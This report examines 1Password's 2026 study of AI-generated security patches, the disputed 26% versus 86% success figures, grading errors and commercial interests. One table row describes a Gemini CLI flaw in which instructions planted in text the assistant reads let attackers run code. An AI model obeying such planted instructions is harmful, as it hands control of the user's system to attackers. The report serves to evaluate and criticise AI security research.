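*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) objects that the scenarios are mostly written by GPT and too technical for the police officers who may be first to respond to an attack. A bigger problem for judging remediation is that the answers are so general. "Manage privileged accounts" could mean dozens of different changes, only some of which would stop the attack. A catalogue also records what experts believed when they wrote it. An answer key copied from Apache's first advice on Log4Shell would have given full marks for the setting that Apache later withdrew.

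Neither AthenaBench nor *GenKubeSec*'s expert review tested advice by carrying it out. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, describes a Microsoft benchmark that comes closest. An AI agent reads reports about attacks and writes rules for detecting them, and the benchmark tests the rules against emulated attacks on Linux, cloud and Kubernetes systems. Detecting an attack doesn't remove the flaw, but the same kind of environment could show whether a recommended countermeasure stops the attack.

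## The dispute over 1Password's 2026 patching study

On 6 August 2026, 1Password, best known for its password manager, published a study in which two leading AI models cleanly fixed a vulnerability in only 26% of attempts. Six weeks later, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reported that 86% of the patches it had counted from the same study blocked the exploit. Both figures can be right because Trail of Bits applied a different check to the patches, which 1Password had released.

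### How the study worked

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"). Each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths.

| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, with some help from the user | 8.3 |
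| Spring AI | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI | Run code by planting instructions in text that the AI assistant reads | 10.0 |

All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet, who led the research team, told Bressers in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that the team wanted flaws too recent for the models to have seen the fixes in training.

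The models were ChatGPT 5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code. Each worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with help from a validator, and free exploration. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in tone, detail and accuracy. Some included wrong advice about the fix, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the bug.

The team generated 20 patches for every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in total. It then removed 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have searched for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

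### The outcomes

The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and one from the other model. The team averaged the two grades.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed, but with wrong changes to behaviour | 20.1% |
| Not fixed | 49.3% |
| Fixed, but with a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
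| Not fixed, and with a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

1Password's blog post on the study, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), combines the last three rows into a failure rate of 53.9%.

The team called a patch "fragile" if it blocked the way to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, attackers could run code by getting their own text into a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, which blocks the proof-of-concept attack. A proper fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

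More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were fragile. They still counted as fixes because the study only required a patch to close all *known* exploit paths. Under PATCHBENCH's stricter security condition, a fragile patch would fail if any other input still triggered the vulnerability. Reviewers labeled patches fragile because they saw a risk in the code, but nobody has shown that every fragile patch has such an input.

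### Several headlines from one dataset

Journalists and 1Password itself described these results differently. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives an overall success rate of 47%, close to the 46.1% from adding the top two rows. That total includes patches that fix the flaw but change the program's behaviour. A December headline on the Japanese news site ITmedia put the share of defective patches at three in four, because it counted only clean fixes as good.

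1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the research team's own page, gives a still lower figure, with 17% of AI-generated patches fixing the vulnerability robustly. That is plausible, since removing slightly more than a third of the 26.0% leaves about 17%. But Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, quotes Hoodlet as saying that only about 17% of the *clean* fixes addressed the root cause. That would be about 4% of all patches, which doesn't fit the other figures, so it was probably a slip.

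The same page reports that 20% of AI-generated patches change the application's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability". This is easy to misread because the 20% is a share of all patches, not just successful ones. Among patches that fixed the flaw without adding a new one, 44% changed behaviour (20.1 of 46.1 percentage points).

The 26.0% clean-fix rate is an average over six vulnerabilities, and 1Password says the rate varied considerably between them. Each vulnerability supplied about a sixth of the patches, so replacing one that the models always fixed with one they never fixed would lower the average by about 17 points. For judging how well AI fixes complex vulnerabilities in general, the study is therefore closer to a sample of six than a sample of 6,080.

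### What wrong guidance does

The accuracy of the guidance in the prompt made a large difference. The ITmedia article *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下 [Yamashita], 2026) gives clean-fix rates for prompts with no advice on the fix and for prompts with a plausible but wrong suggestion. The table combines these with 1Password's figure for correct guidance and Underhill's figures for how often the patch fixed the vulnerability at all.

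| Guidance in the prompt | Vulnerability fixed | Clean fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

The two columns may not cover exactly the same prompts, but clean fixes make up just under half of all fixes in each row.

1Password's post gives a clean-fix rate of 15% for prompts with incorrect information, twice Yamashita's figure. The 15% may cover a wider group of prompts, including those that were wrong about the cause of the flaw as well as those that were wrong about the fix. It is also suspiciously close to 15.2%, the share of patches that fixed the vulnerability at all, so someone may have used the wrong number.

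The models often followed a bad suggestion even when their own tools had turned up evidence against it. Correct guidance raised the fix rate by about 15 percentage points compared with giving none, and wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. At those rates, guidance from a developer who is unsure of the diagnosis helps on average only if it is right more than about 70% of the time (35.2 ÷ 49.8). The exact threshold depends on the graders, but the gap between correct and wrong guidance is large enough that a good deal of grading error would not eliminate it.

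Underhill reports that more detailed prompts also raised the fix rate, from 51.8% to 76.3%, but did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities.

### Problems with the grading

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer attacked the study's grading in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, using evidence from the study's own paper. The most serious problem is the reference fix for Copy Fail. The kernel maintainers had fixed this flaw by reversing an earlier change, but their fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change. The graders' answer key included the faulty fix but not the correction.

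The 1Password team later compared 783 of the Copy Fail patches with the corrected code, without using a model as the judge. It found the kernel's off-by-one error in 248 of them, but the graders had noticed it in only 24.

The study's headline rate for new vulnerabilities, 4.5%, therefore leaves out 224 patches with a known bug. Counting them would raise it to about 8%. Removing them from the clean fixes would lower the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 22% if the graders had scored all 224 as clean, but some had probably already failed for other reasons.

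The Chrome results had a similar problem. The flaw was a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Roughly 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved this error into a callback, a function that runs later, and the graders scored many of these patches as clean.

Both errors made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would make the study's conclusion more pessimistic. That is hard to reconcile with Ottenheimer's charge of disinformation against AI patching. The authors also documented both errors and published the patches that reveal them. Ottenheimer makes a stronger criticism of how 1Password presented the results, pointing out that the original blog post gave the headline rates without mentioning problems described about 20 pages into the paper.

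Ottenheimer also objects that the automatic grades matched the 1Password team's own review only 65.9% of the time, and concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. This assumes that the human reviewers were always right, but careful reviewers often disagreed in the Google experiment described earlier. The 1Password team also used disagreements between the two models to pick out cases for human review. If the 65.9% comes mainly from those cases, agreement on the easier ones was probably higher. A mismatch between "clean" and "fixed with changed behaviour" also matters much less than one between "clean" and "not fixed", but both lower the agreement rate equally.

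### No human baseline

The study did not test human developers on the same six flaws under the same conditions. Ottenheimer points out that the paper contains two human fixes that somebody checked, and both were defective. One was the kernel's fix for Copy Fail. The other came from the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, who wrote their own patch instead of using one from Trail of Bits and introduced a crash that a client could trigger.

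Two cases are too few to estimate a human failure rate, and the larger studies of human fixes described earlier didn't select for complex flaws. So nobody knows whether people would fail less than 26% of the time on these tasks.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to ship AI patches without review only needs to know how often they are wrong. But Mierczuk and colleagues also argue, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that judging a patch for a complex vulnerability takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one, so reviewing AI patches may waste an expert's time. To test that argument, someone would have to measure how long experts take to write and to review these fixes, and how often they get each wrong.

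Generating the patches was cheap, averaging $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the validation cycle. 1Password notes that these figures leave out the cost of confirming that a patch really works.

### Trail of Bits and the 86%

Trail of Bits published its review, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September. According to Wheeler's summary in the OpenSSF guidance, Trail of Bits objected to the set-up because some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings.

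The researchers deliberately included wrong instructions in some prompts, which produced one of the study's more useful results. But the headline figure of 26.0% averages those results with all the others. The researchers chose how many of the nine prompts contained bad advice, and a different mix would have changed the figure even with the same models.

The ban on testing is harder to defend as a measure of what agents can do, since much of an agent's advantage comes from running its patch and revising it. Default settings fairly test what an ordinary user gets, but they can't show the best the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since the experiment.

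Trail of Bits then counted how many patches blocked the exploit that came with each task. Excluding cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) did. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself considers this figure an upper bound and far too generous, because blocking one exploit is not a full repair, as the repeated attacks in *P2Patch* showed.

### Why 26% and 86% are not rivals

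The percentages from this dataset differ in what they count, which patches they cover and who or what decided.

| Figure | What counts as a success | Patches included | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | The supplied exploit no longer works | 3,067, without apparent copies of the official fix | Whether the exploit is blocked |
| 46.1% | All known exploit paths closed, no new vulnerability | 6,080, from prompts of mixed accuracy | Grades from two models |
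| 31% | As above, with behaviour unchanged | Only those from prompts with correct guidance | Grades from two models |
| 26.0% | As above, with behaviour unchanged | 6,080, from prompts of mixed accuracy | Grades from two models |
| 17% | As above, and not fragile | 6,080, from prompts of mixed accuracy | Grades from two models, plus an assessment of fragility |

A patch that blocks the PoC exploit counts toward the 86% exploit-blocking rate but not the 26% clean-fix rate if it rejects valid input or leaves a parallel route open. Every clean fix should also block the exploit, so a clean-fix rate well below the exploit-blocking rate is to be expected. Opus 4.8 showed a similar gap on PATCHBENCH.

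The two numbers cover different patches, so dividing them (60 ÷ 86) doesn't give a valid false discovery rate and doesn't show that 70% of the exploit-blocking patches were bad. The 3,067 are about half of the 6,080, and removing copied fixes can't explain all of the difference, since 1Password's own check had already taken out 400 suspected cases. Calculating a proper rate would require running both checks on the same patches, which the public data makes possible.

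The published figures still give some idea of where the gap comes from. Correct guidance raised the clean-fix rate from 26% to 31%, so the bad advice explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the definition of success. With the richest prompts and behaviour changes allowed, the graders' fix rate was 76.3%, about 10 points below the exploit rate from Trail of Bits. Those 10 points could reflect exploit routes that the patches missed, errors by the graders, or the different selection of patches.

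### Objections to the scholarship

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, mostly criticises the 1Password paper as a piece of research. The 1Password paper cites only 19 sources, many of them company blog posts, and claims there is "very little prior work" in its specific area. Hussain names Meta's AutoPatchBench as an obvious omission. SEC-bench, PatchEval and PVBench had also appeared before the paper, so the claim is hard to defend.

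The omissions matter beyond courtesy because Wei and colleagues had already found in 2025 that language models were unreliable graders of patches. Anyone designing a study around model graders needed to know that.

Hussain also found smaller errors. A diagram's caption refers to asterisks that aren't in the diagram, and the text describes 2.8 as roughly 4. The paper uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry, which is not what the term means in scholarly publishing. noze's *Model-generated patches*, a company blog post about the study, repeats the term, describing the study as "peer reviewed" by the three.

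These objections don't show that 26% is wrong, and Hussain doesn't offer a better number. Hussain argues, correctly, that a critic can show that a claim is unsupported without finding the correct answer. The objections are therefore a reason for caution about the paper, but they provide little evidence about the models.

### 1Password's response

1Password revised both the post and the paper on 26 October. The paper's title originally made a claim about "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches". The new title limits the claim to patches for "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", the kind of flaw the team tested. The post's original wording, as quoted by noze, described 26.0% only as the average success rate. The post now says that the 26% came from "initial information of mixed correctness", and also gives the 31% for correct guidance.

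1Password also partly accepts the criticism from Trail of Bits. It says it meant to model realistic constraints, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken guidance, and that these may have limited what the agents could produce. It suggests testing whether stronger verification would change the outcomes. In feedback included in the revised post, Anthropic recommends checking patches by running the code instead of inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers, which would also have improved the study's own grading.

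The headline rates did not change. Yamashita's December article, which cites the revised edition, still gives the rate of new vulnerabilities as 4.5%, so that figure apparently still leaves out most of the Copy Fail patches that have the kernel's bug.

The study's hypothesis changed oddly between the August paper and the revised post. In the paper, it was that the models would leave a flaw unfixed or add a new one more than 30% of the time. In the post, it was that they would succeed more than 67% of the time. The results confirm the first version and refute the second. The most likely explanation is loose wording, since SecurityBrief UK reported in August that the team had expected stronger results. The change doesn't affect the data, but it means the hypothesis can't be used to judge how surprising the results were.

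According to the revised post, Hoodlet co-authored the August paper but not the October updates. The released dataset has all 6,480 patches, including the 400 the team excluded. 1Password has also published its testing software, so other teams can run it on vulnerabilities they have already fixed.

### Commercial interests

1Password sells security products, and the study was the first paper from its new research team, Off-by-1 Labs. In August the team's web page showed the study's most striking percentages above links to product demonstrations and sales material. News coverage of the results is useful publicity for the company whether or not it sells a patching tool.

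Trail of Bits had a more direct stake because it is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project that uses OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. The 1Password paper includes a case study criticising two of the project's patches, so when Trail of Bits reviewed the paper, it was also answering criticism of a project it helps to run. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models wrote the patches, both promote AI for security work.

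According to Hussain, the study's three authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain adds that the paper mentions only Trail of Bits engineers in connection with Patch the Planet, although two other companies, Calif and HackerOne, also took part.
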